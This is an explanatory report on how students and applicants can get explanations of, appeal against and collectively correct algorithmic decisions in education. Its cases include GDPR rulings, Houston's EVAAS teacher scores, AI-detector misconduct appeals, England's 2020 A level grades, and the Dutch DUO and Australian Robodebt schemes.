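A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit. A court-appointed expert thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so she could check the answer.

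The Court of Justice instead held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. A national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

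Lina's "half a point more in maths" is an explanation of that kind. It's short, and she can understand it and act on it or dispute it. But the ruling doesn't require anyone to show that the rule was a good one. And for a model that uses dozens of inputs, several different changes might each have reversed the result, so a company could pick the one that makes its system look most reasonable.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally barred access that would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. A European university couldn't refuse an explanation just because its vendor considers the model confidential, but it might have to get the details from the vendor first, which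 makes the terms of their contract important.

The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which since the SCHUFA ruling can include a score. A university that rejects its 300 lowest-scoring applicants without reading their files would owe each of them an explanation. If officers read every file and give the score little weight, the university probably wouldn't have to explain. Applicants could still use the GDPR's general right of access to get their scores, which are personal data, and to check that the grades behind them were correct.

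### When a person makes the decision

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them. Someone affected by such a decision can get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, provided that it has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A separate article requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system.

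Lina might find it more useful to know how the system was used than how it works. She would have a strong complaint if she were told "nobody opened your file because you were in band 4", but not if she were told "an officer read your file and saw that you were in band 4", even though the model is the same in both cases. The "main elements of the decision" would presumably include the officer's own reasons, though no court has yet settled how detailed they must be.

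The right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, which is now postponed to December 2027, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then. The Act's definition of AI may also exclude a simple weighted sum. If so, the Act wouldn't cover the spreadsheets that many French committees use, although they do the same job as systems it does cover.

### Records and reasons in the United States

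Rejected applicants to US colleges get only a form letter with no explanation, according to Student Privacy Compass' *The Tangled Web of College Admissions, Data, and Privacy*. The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), doesn't help them much because it doesn't count someone as a student until they have attended the college. FERPA lets students inspect their education records at any college that takes federal education funding. The college has 45 days to comply, and it must respond to reasonable requests to explain what the records mean.

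The law lets an applicant who enrols ask to see the admission file, including any score the college has kept in it, but gives a rejected applicant no such right. It covers only what the college still holds. Colleges may generally destroy records that nobody has asked to see, and an officer's private notes are exempt if the officer hasn't shared them.

FERPA is more promising for risk scores, because those systems score people who are already students. A score that the university or its vendor stores under a student's name is probably an education record, so the student could ask to see it and to have "high risk" explained. But if a system overwrites its scores every term, students can't inspect last year's, and the right to see a record doesn't extend to the model that produced it. Many students also can't use this right because they don't know that a score exists.

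Public-records laws are good for finding out how a system works, but they don't provide reasons for one person's outcome. Every state has one, and its residents can use it to ask a public university for contracts, manuals and internal presentations. Several states, such as Virginia and Tennessee, limit the right to their own citizens, so applicants from elsewhere may not be able to use it. The Markup used public-records requests to find that several universities' risk scores included race. At UNC, internal documents showed how the university used essay scores. These laws generally don't cover private colleges, and vendors can often have material withheld as a trade secret.

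An American applicant may learn from a newspaper how a university's essay scorer works but never find out what score it gave their own essay. In France, a refused applicant can ask for the reasons for the decision, but a newspaper can't demand the university's formula.

### Whether disclosure invites gaming

Universities also argue that applicants will adapt to any criteria they know about. This is true, but whether adapting does any harm depends on what applicants change.

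If Lina learns the weights before her final year, she will see that an extra point in maths adds 0.5 to her average and an extra point in French only 0.2. She may then work harder at maths, which should please the university if the course needs maths. According to AEF info's *Parcoursup : la Cour des comptes recommande de rendre publics les critères* (2020), France's Court of Auditors counted this as a benefit of publication, because pupils could work on the subjects they knew were decisive.

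The objection is much stronger when applicants can raise a score without getting any better at what it's supposed to measure. If a university revealed that its essay scorer gives higher marks for long words, applicants would fill the next year's essays with them. The score would become less useful, and honest writers would lose out to those who wrote to suit the software. A university could reasonably tell applicants which qualities it marks and how often the software agrees with human readers, and show the exact text features only to an independent auditor. It might also ask whether it should use a measure that stops working once people understand it.

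Some criteria, such as which school an applicant attended, are almost impossible to game, so keeping their weight secret protects nothing. An applicant's school may still matter a great deal. The Court of Auditors wanted to hide this information from the committees and replace it with a correction based on the gap between pupils' coursework grades and their exam results. Applicants have most to gain from disclosure of criteria they can't change, since they can still contest the rule.

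Some applicants will adapt even to secret criteria, and they will tend to be the ones who can pay for coaching. Courbon and Gumbs describe worried French families turning to private admissions coaches. A coach who sees hundreds of results can work out roughly what a committee wants.

Publishing only after each round, as France does, delays gaming by a year at most unless the committee changes its criteria. A university that isn't sure how much harm publication would do could publish exact coefficients for a random half of its courses. After a year or two, it could compare the two halves to see whether applicants' grades and essays had shifted towards the published weights and whether admitted students did worse.

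## How a student can appeal

An explanation is of little use to a student if nobody has to review the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They have an explanation, but they can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it.

### The parts of an appeal

An appeal works only if it has all six of these parts:

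1. A known decision: the student knows that the university decided something about them.
2. Standing: the rules let this person appeal.
3. Permitted grounds: the reviewer may consider the student's objection, such as a wrong grade in the file.
4. An independent reviewer: someone who didn't make the decision looks at it afresh and can change it.
5. A deadline: the student has time to prepare, and the university has to answer while the answer still matters.
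6. A remedy: winning changes something.

In the table, Lina is the invented applicant whom a university narrowly rejected. Rosa, also invented, gave up chemistry after an adviser saw her risk score and suggested another major. Sam was struggling, but the model rated him as safe and no adviser called.

| Part | Lina, refused a place | Rosa, steered away from chemistry | Sam, never offered help |
|---|---|---|---|
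| Known decision | Yes, though perhaps not the score's part in it | No, because the records show her own choice | No, because nothing happened |
| Standing | Often not, because she never became a student | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted grounds | Usually only errors of fact or procedure | Few, because advice isn't a ruling | Few, unless the university promised to contact students like him |
| Independent reviewer | Often the same admissions office | Perhaps another adviser, who sees the same score | Perhaps a complaints officer |
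| Deadline | Short, because the course fills up | May pass before she hears about the score | May pass before he hears about the score |
| Remedy | A place, if any are left | A return to chemistry, perhaps a year behind | Help that comes too late for the term he failed |

Lina's appeal tends to fail on standing, while Rosa's and Sam's fail at the first step. Rosa can't appeal against her own choice, even if she would have stayed in chemistry without the score. Her university could instead offer a second opinion from a chemist who hasn't seen the score. Sam needs a complaints procedure, which many universities run separately from appeals and which can cover a failure to act.

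Students also need evidence. Stewart analysed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in areas such as jobs, credit and benefits. Among the finished cases, people who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who got none won one of 11. The gap probably overstates how much evidence helps. Stewart attributes it largely to selection, and one person coded all the cases. In borderline cases, that person counted claimants as having some evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so strong cases were more likely to be put in the group with evidence.

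Stewart proposes letting people rerun the system with changed inputs to see whether the result changes, without showing them its inner workings. Lina could find out whether she would have been admitted from a different school. Applicants could also use such a tool to learn how to game the score, so a university might offer it only after the decision and only through an ombudsman.

### Internal appeals and academic judgement

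Most students have to start with the university's own procedure. *Student academic misconduct*, from Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, describes the usual steps: read the policy, gather evidence, write a letter, attend a hearing and wait for the committee's decision. Universities commonly accept appeals based on a procedural mistake, bias, or evidence the student couldn't have given earlier.

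An appeal that only disputes academic judgement rarely succeeds, because an outsider can't judge whether an essay deserved 68 instead of 62. But if software proposed the 62 and a lecturer only clicked "Confirm", there may have been no expert opinion to protect. The university could reply that choosing to rely on the software was itself an academic judgement, so this argument may fail. A student who can show that the software read the wrong file has a much easier case, because that is a question of fact.

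A student can win an appeal and still be harmed by the delay. At Australian Catholic University, which relied on AI-detection software, a nursing student spent six months under investigation with "results withheld" on her transcript, according to WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software*. She could have missed out on a graduate job as a result, even if the university cleared her. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them.

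### Complaints bodies in England, Wales and Australia

In England and Wales, a student who has finished the internal procedure can complain for free to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), normally within 12 months. The OIA examines whether the university followed its rules and reached a reasonable decision. It can recommend that the university reconsider or pay compensation, and universities nearly always comply.

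By law, the OIA can't remake an academic judgement. It could ask whether Rosa's adviser gave her accurate information, but not whether she would have made a good chemist. Sam could complain that the university hadn't provided support it had promised.

Lina couldn't complain to the OIA, because it serves only current and former students and doesn't review decisions to refuse someone a place. It therefore can't examine admissions scores, which affect someone's education more than any other score. She could instead complain to the university, use the UK's safeguards for automated decisions if they apply, or ask a court for judicial review, which is expensive and rarely succeeds against academic decisions.

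Since February 2025, students in Australia have been able to complain to the National Student Ombudsman if they think their university handled an appeal badly. Like the OIA, the Ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations but can't overturn a decision, and it leaves academic judgement to universities.

### The right to contest in data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR offers a route open to applicants as well as students. Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions*, explains that if one of the article's exceptions allows a fully automated decision, the person can generally contest it, give their point of view and have a human intervene. If a European university rejected applicants without anyone reading their applications, and no exception applied, they could instead complain to the data protection authority or sue.

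The regulation barely describes what the human has to do. Svetlichnaya cites advice on credit scoring from the EU's own data protection supervisor, who said the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should consider everything relevant, including anything the affected person adds. A Council of Europe recommendation includes a chance to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a decision made without automation. For an applicant whose file nobody has read, this would mean an officer reads it, but it wouldn't guarantee a place. Rosa would probably fall outside Article 22 because an adviser was involved. The EU's AI Act doesn't add a right to contest a decision.

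*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares ways of designing such a right. The law can use a rule, which settles details such as time limits in advance, or a standard, which states only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details for later. Under either, the law can set only a process or also give people grounds on which to win. These two choices produce four forms, shown here with invented wording for a university.

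| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Applicants may contest an automated refusal | Applicants may contest an automated refusal that is inaccurate or discriminatory |
| Rule | Applicants may request a review within 14 days, and the university must answer within 21 | The same time limits, and the university must make an offer if a wrong grade caused the refusal |

Article 22 is close to the first form. That form is flexible, but it lets each university decide how thorough a review to offer, and an applicant can complete the process without knowing what would make an appeal succeed. The last form is the easiest to use and enforce, but nobody can list every kind of error in advance. A university could combine the forms by setting fixed deadlines and a few grounds that always succeed, plus a general ground for anything unexpected.

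Kaminski and Urban want an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, in addition to audits and other checks on whole systems. Their abstract mentions university admissions among the uses of AI that concern them. The main practical objection is cost, which is especially high when a university rejects most of its applicants.

### Why American courts rarely intervene

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires public bodies to use fair procedures before taking away something a person has a legal claim to, such as a job under contract. Courts have generally held that applicants have no such claim to a university place. Students already at a public university have stronger protection, but two Supreme Court rulings limit it.

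- In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), a medical school had dismissed Charlotte Horowitz in her final year, mainly because of her clinical work. The court held that she had no right to a formal hearing, because the school had warned her and made a careful decision. Seven practising doctors had assessed her. Dismissal for misconduct requires more procedure than dismissal for academic reasons.
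- In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the university had dismissed Scott Ewing for failing an exam that it had let other students retake. The court held that judges should override an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted norms that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

The wording in *Ewing* could help a student whom a university dismissed because of a risk score. It's hard to say that a committee that approves a vendor's list is exercising professional judgement in the way that seven doctors who have watched someone work are. This argument is largely untested, and a court would probably defer to the committee if its members had read the student's file and agreed with the score. The argument wouldn't help Rosa or Sam, because the university never formally took anything away from them.

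Due process doesn't bind private universities, so their students usually argue that the university broke a contract, citing the handbook or catalogue as evidence of its terms. Courts enforce specific promises but won't judge the general quality of teaching. In *Ross v. Creighton University* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected a former basketball player's claim that he had received a bad education, but let him argue that the university had failed to deliver particular services it had promised. Sam would have a reasonable claim if the handbook promised a call to every student who missed two assignments, but almost none if it only said that the university cares about student success, so universities have a reason to promise less.

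Students at both kinds of university can use FERPA, the federal student-records law, to request the correction of an inaccurate or misleading record. If the university refuses, it must offer a hearing, and a student who loses can add a statement to the record. A student can use this process to fix a mistyped grade that lowered a score, but not to challenge the judgement behind a correctly recorded grade. A correctly calculated risk score probably couldn't be challenged this way either. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't sue a university for violating FERPA.

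Colorado's new law goes somewhat further for decisions made from January 1, 2027. An organisation that uses a covered system must describe the system's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The organisation doesn't have to correct a prediction or score, and the person gets no new right to sue.

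Universities can comply through their existing FERPA procedures if these give parents and eligible students a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration. But under FERPA, a person isn't a student until they attend, so a rejected applicant like Lina might have a right to review but no procedure for requesting it. The attorney general's rules could fix this.

### Houston's secret scores

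The most useful American ruling on a score that nobody could check came in a lawsuit that Houston teachers brought over their ratings. Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the district rated teachers with EVAAS, software that compares the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average. Its vendor, SAS, kept the method secret even from the district.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes a school district that made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. A difference of a hundredth of a point could put a teacher in a lower band.

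Teachers got a general account of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but couldn't reproduce their scores. Their expert witness couldn't either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would. The district never audited the scores. It also told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate a score after finding a mistake, because that would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

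The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested independently, and an appeals court found this unfair. The judge held that the teachers likewise needed a way to test the accuracy of their scores.

The district argued that the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but concluded that a public body should drop a policy if the algorithm's secrecy prevents fair procedure. The district also argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could disregard. The judge replied that this "beggars belief", given the district's goal of removing teachers with low scores. Universities often describe their scores as one factor among many, and a court could likewise test that claim by looking at the targets and instructions that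 staff receive.

But the teachers won only on procedure. The judge rejected their claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" that achieve little. A student who relied on the ruling could therefore demand a way to check whether a score was calculated correctly, but could not demand a better measure.

The ruling allowed the procedural claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled before the court decided it. According to a press release that Ravitch (2017) reposted, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge. It had already told the court that it ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) said the settlement would end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet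 that standard.

Most of the teachers had a legal claim to their jobs, so the closest comparison is a student at a public university who loses a scholarship partway through a degree because of a score. Lina couldn't use the ruling, but her ranking shares one weakness with EVAAS, which is that correcting one person's score can move others up or down. An admissions office would need to decide how to handle this before it sends offers.

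### What students accused by AI detectors have won

Courts and complaints bodies have rarely ruled on admission scores, but they have ruled on detection software, which estimates whether AI wrote a student's work. The question in those cases is different, though the students also had to challenge a number that a machine produced.

The OIA published summaries of six complaints on July 15, 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In one, an autistic student received a mark of zero despite providing planning notes. The student argued that the detector was biased against their writing style, and that it had flagged an earlier essay that the university later accepted as genuine. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university hadn't properly considered this evidence. The university then reconsidered and found no misconduct.

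The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student whom the university called to an oral examination after Turnitin, a widely used detector, flagged their coursework. The student said they had trouble remembering the work because so much time had passed. The university gave them zero, partly because they hadn't shown that they wrote it. The OIA found the complaint justified. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes another case, in which the OIA partly upheld a complaint after a university failed to consider whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native English speakers. But the OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners they had used AI in a dissertation without declaring it.

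OIA's *Casework note* sets out what it expects of universities:

- The university has to prove misconduct. The student doesn't have to disprove it.
- The student gets all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report.
- Decision-makers understand the software's strengths and limits, and weigh its result against other evidence.
- They give clear reasons for their findings and for the penalty.

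Orion Newby sued Adelphi University, a private institution in New York, after a professor accused him of using AI for an essay. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* reports that Turnitin had given the essay a score of 100 percent and that his internal appeal had failed. The university's violation report didn't explain how Turnitin arrived at the score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newby sued under a state procedure for challenging arbitrary decisions. On January 28, 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear his record, Newsday reported. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling because the state Supreme Court, which heard the case, is a trial court despite its name.

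These cases suggest that a student can successfully challenge a machine's output without learning how the machine works, if the university ignored other evidence or failed to give good reasons. But these students had advantages that Lina doesn't. Their universities had to prove a specific accusation, and some students could use notes or earlier essays to dispute the score. A rejected applicant hasn't been accused of anything, and has no draft to prove that they deserved the ninth decile instead of the sixth.

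Shifting the burden of proof to the university could reduce this disadvantage. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator of an AI system should have to show that a contested decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. An admissions appeal could require the university to show that it used the right data, followed its published procedure and had a person read the file. It would be unreasonable to make the university prove that Lina was a worse applicant than everyone it admitted.

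### Whether selective universities can afford appeals

The university in Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment rejected about 18,500 of 19,545 applicants. Rereading each of their files for half an hour would take more than 9,000 hours. Even if only one in ten appealed, rereading their files would take more than 900 hours, at the time of year when staff are busiest.

There are objections to appeals besides cost. Places are limited, so a successful appeal must either add a place or take one from another applicant. A second reader may also disagree with the first simply because two good applicants are hard to tell apart, and replacing one debatable judgement with another doesn't make admissions fairer. Applicants with pushy parents or paid coaches would probably appeal more often.

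These are good reasons not to offer everyone a full reconsideration, but they don't justify offering nothing. Checking whether the university used the right grades takes perhaps five minutes, so 1,850 requests would take about 154 hours. Whether a grade is wrong is also a question of fact, not judgement. The university could hold back a few places until the deadline for these checks has passed, and include a short form with every refusal so that applicants can request a check without a coach's help.

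Appeals can also save work. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on government uses of AI, notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error and save money in the long run. If five applicants from one school report the same error in how their transcripts were read, the university can check every applicant from that school. But it will notice the pattern only if someone collects the appeals and reviews them together.

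The argument that appeals take too much staff time is weakest for applicants whose files nobody opened, since an appeal would be the first time a person read them. An officer could read the file without seeing the score, along with a few files from applicants near the cut-off, so that the officer doesn't treat the appeal as a sign of a weak application. If one in ten of 300 such applicants appealed, the 30 readings would take about 15 hours, plus the time for the comparison files.

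## Errors that affect a whole group at once

Appeals correct errors one student at a time. That works reasonably well for separate human mistakes, but one faulty rule can produce hundreds of errors, and most of the students affected may never appeal.

### Why a faulty rule is different

An admissions officer who misreads one file will probably read the next one correctly, but a faulty rule produces the same error whenever the same facts come up. Suppose a university uses software to convert foreign grades to its own scale, and someone has entered one country's top grade as a bare pass. Every strong applicant from that country gets a score that is too low. A second officer might notice a colleague's mistake, but running the software again produces the same wrong score.

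The algorithm's errors also fall on people who have something in common, such as their country. Admissions officers' mistakes would be scattered, and some would help applicants, so no single country would lose many places. An applicant can't see this pattern from one rejection, which looks like any other from a selective university.

Human mistakes can be correlated too, since officers trained by the same people may share a prejudice. But they would rarely apply it in exactly the same way to every file.

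Suppose a university scores 20,000 applicants and gets 2 percent of the scores, or 400, wrong. If 5 percent of those 400 applicants appeal, the university receives 20 appeals about real errors. Even if it upholds all 20, the other 380 applicants still have the wrong score. The 20 are also easy to overlook. If 2 percent of the other 19,600 applicants appeal, the office has 412 appeals to read. Four officers sharing the work would each see about five real errors among 103 appeals, and might treat each error as an isolated mistake.

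Errors with a shared cause are, however, easier to find. Once somebody works out that the conversion table caused one wrong score, a database search can find the other 399 in minutes, which no search could do for 400 unrelated errors.

### How England calculated exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use for admission. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

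Ofqual decided not to use most of the teachers' grades as they stood. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), those grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in one year. Teachers said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools also graded more generously than others, so using their grades would have penalised students with strict teachers. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, so the model relied on the rankings.

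Ofqual illustrates the method with a school that entered 35 students for a subject.

1. The model started with the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, when 42.7 percent of students got a B or better.
2. It compared the year groups using exams that students had taken at 16. On national patterns, 43.7 percent of the 2020 group would get a B or better, compared with 38.3 percent of the earlier groups.
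3. It added this difference of 5.4 points to the school's past result, but first multiplied it by 0.89, because only 31 of the 35 students had usable earlier results. This gave 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or about 47.5 percent.
4. It applied the teachers' ranking. Seventeen students out of 35 was as close as the model could get to 47.5 percent, so the student ranked 17th got a B and the student ranked 18th got a C.
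5. It adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could move students who were close to one.

In a class of this size, a student's grade depended on their rank and on how other people had done. If the teachers had given 22 students a B or better, those ranked 18th to 22nd would have dropped below a B at the fourth step, however good their work was. The student ranked last received a fail because about one in 20 of the school's earlier students had failed. At a school where nobody had recently earned an A*, even an outstanding student might have been unable to get one.

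### Why small classes did better

Past results from a few students predict very little, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the total number in earlier years, so a class of 10 with 30 earlier students counted as 15. Above 15, students got the model's grades. Below a lower threshold, they got their teachers' grades, and between the two thresholds Ofqual combined the model's grades with the teachers'.

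This was a sensible response to weak data, but it meant only some students kept the generous grades. The table uses figures from Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The table's last three columns show the share of A level grades that were A or A*.

| Type of school | Entries in small classes that kept teachers' grades | 2019 | 2020, calculated | 2020, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 8.3% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
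| Academies (state-funded) | 4.4% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Further education colleges | 5.9% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 0.6% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

Under the calculated grades, independent schools gained 5.4 points, while sixth-form colleges gained almost nothing. Ofqual attributed such differences mainly to small classes. But without the classes that kept their teachers' grades, the figure for independent schools would still have been about 47.7 percent. The partial weighting for slightly larger classes may explain some of the remaining difference.

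Ofqual also tested for bias related to students' protected characteristics and social background, and found no evidence of it. This is compatible with the table, which compares types of school instead.

### Lowered grades, lost places and the reversal

When students got their results on August 13, 39.1 percent of 718,276 A level grades were lower than the teachers' grades and 2.2 percent were higher. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.3 percent of all grades fell by two and 0.2 percent by three or more, according to Research Professional News' *But Ucas reveals record number of disadvantaged young people heading to university* (2020). Ofqual's figures imply that about two-thirds of A level students had at least one grade lowered.

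Not all of these reductions were errors, because many of the teachers' grades were too high. Nobody can count the errors, since the students never sat the exams. But the model was less precise than its national results suggested. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 data, it predicted grades to within one grade for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of 55 subjects. A difference of one grade matters a great deal in England, where universities usually make offers conditional on specific grades.

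The number of young people going to university was still higher on results day than a year earlier. The damage was therefore mostly to individual students who lost a particular place, and a national total can't show those losses.

The appeal grounds were too narrow to help most of these students. They couldn't appeal against their teachers' ranking or the model. A school could appeal on their behalf, mainly by showing that it or the exam board had used the wrong data, or that its past results were a poor guide to that year's students. In the example above, the student ranked 18th would have had no grounds for appeal if the school's data were correct, because the model had done what Ofqual designed it to do.

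On August 17 the government abandoned the calculated grades. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* quotes Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, as saying the process had produced "more significant inconsistencies than can be resolved through an appeals process". Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) left appeals open only to schools and colleges, and only for administrative errors in the information they had submitted.

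The reversal was quick, applied automatically and lowered no student's grade, but universities had already started to fill their places. UCAS, the national admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but some courses had no room, and universities asked some students to wait a year.

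The reversal also brought back the uneven grading between schools that the model was meant to correct. The share of A and A* grades rose 17.1 percentage points from 2019 at independent schools and 9.7 points at sixth-form colleges. Students with strict teachers got no adjustment to make up for more generous grading at other schools. A mass correction can therefore be unfair to some people even when it is much better than leaving the errors in place.

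### The International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB) is a school qualification that universities around the world accept. The organisation that runs it also cancelled its exams in 2020 and calculated grades partly from schools' past results. It refused requests to publish its model and denied that the model was an algorithm, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*.

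Norwegian graduates and their parents complained to their government, and the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) asked the organisation to explain how its grading differed from a normal year. Norway's data protection authority also acted under the GDPR, which requires organisations to process personal data, including grades, fairly and to keep it accurate. On August 8 the authority issued a draft decision ordering the organisation to redo its final grades (O'Hare and Amparbeng, *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*). It objected to grades based on "school context" and "historical data", and gave the organisation until August 21 to respond.

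On August 17, the same day as England's reversal, the IB organisation adjusted its results and promised that no student's grade would fall. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) suggests that the Norwegian investigation may have contributed, though the organisation also faced wider public criticism. It is unclear whether the Norwegian authority ever made its order final. By August 28, lawyers at Mishcon de Reya were discussing whether the case would pass to the UK regulator (*Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?*, 2020).

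Still, the draft order shows that a single regulator could challenge the method behind everyone's grades, while an individual student could usually question only their own grade.

### The Dutch student-finance checks

In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. DUO, the government's student-finance agency, checked whether recipients lived at the address they gave. From 2012 to 2023, it used a simple score from 0 to 180 to choose whom to check (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Students got more points for being in vocational education, being younger and living close to their parents. DUO treated anyone with 60 points or more as high risk.

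Staff went through the resulting list and chose students for a home visit. An outside company then visited them or questioned their neighbours, and DUO decided whether to reclaim the grant and add a fine. At least two people therefore considered each case before the student lost any money.

The score didn't use ethnicity, but *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, uses national statistics to show how the 2014 checks affected students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

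| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22% |
| Rated high risk by the score | 42,800 | 36% |
| Selected by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86% |

The score made these students twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to count as high risk. After staff had chosen from the list, these students were 6.2 times as likely to face a check. Human review had made the bias worse, and a test of the score alone would have missed most of it. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials discriminated deliberately. Their instructions may have caused some of the gap, for example by exempting student houses from visits.

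DUO found more misuse among students with a migration background because it checked them far more often, so the last row doesn't prove that they cheated more. The random samples were too small to show the true rates, but large enough to show that age and type of education predicted misuse too poorly to justify using them. Distance from parents had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

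### Why appeals didn't expose the pattern

Many of these students did object. DUO's 2014 data include about 1,290 objections, 85 percent of them from students with a non-European background. DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of a student's origin, so the appeal procedure itself showed no bias. But each objection concerned whether one student lived at one address, and nobody compared the students who objected with those DUO had never visited.

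Journalists found the pattern by pooling cases. They spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023). The lawyers reported that 97.6 percent of these students had a migration background. Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces* cites this figure as the trigger for the inquiry. Students who hire a lawyer aren't a representative sample, but official statistics later confirmed the general pattern.

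The education minister stopped the selection process in June 2023 and replaced it with random checks. In October 2024 a court annulled one student's penalty because DUO had obtained its evidence through discriminatory selection. The next month, the minister announced in Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand since 2012, for about 10,000 students, at a cost of €61 million. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority found the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful that same month.

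Only about 80 cases were still before the courts, and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen closed ones. If the ministry had corrected only these two groups of cases, it would have helped about one student in a hundred. It accepted that some students who had misused the grant would also get their money back, because it could no longer fairly separate them from the others. It also expected automatic correction to cost less than handling thousands of individual requests.

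Repayment didn't cover all the harm. In April 2026 the state accepted liability for damages, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). It planned to offer €500 to about 12,000 students who had been visited but not penalised, and €2,000 plus interest to the roughly 10,000 whom DUO had penalised. Penalised students could instead try to prove a larger loss, but they would give up the fixed offer and might get less. The scheme was expected to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030, by which time some students will have waited more than 15 years.

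A university could easily repeat the Dutch error, because its records include each student's age, course and distance from home. The Dutch system was simple enough to work out by hand, so avoiding machine learning would not have prevented the error.

### Robodebt and Michigan

From 2015 to 2019, under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency used annual tax records to estimate what people had earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits with no earnings would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. The agency treated the difference between estimated and reported earnings as a sign of a possible debt, and people had to find old payslips to disprove the estimate. Those who couldn't, or who never saw the agency's letter, often ended up with a debt.

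This reversed the normal burden of proof for hundreds of thousands of people. In 2019 the government conceded in a test case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A group lawsuit led to a further A$112 million in compensation. A university would make the same mistake if it withdrew a bursary because of an estimate and left the student to prove the estimate wrong.

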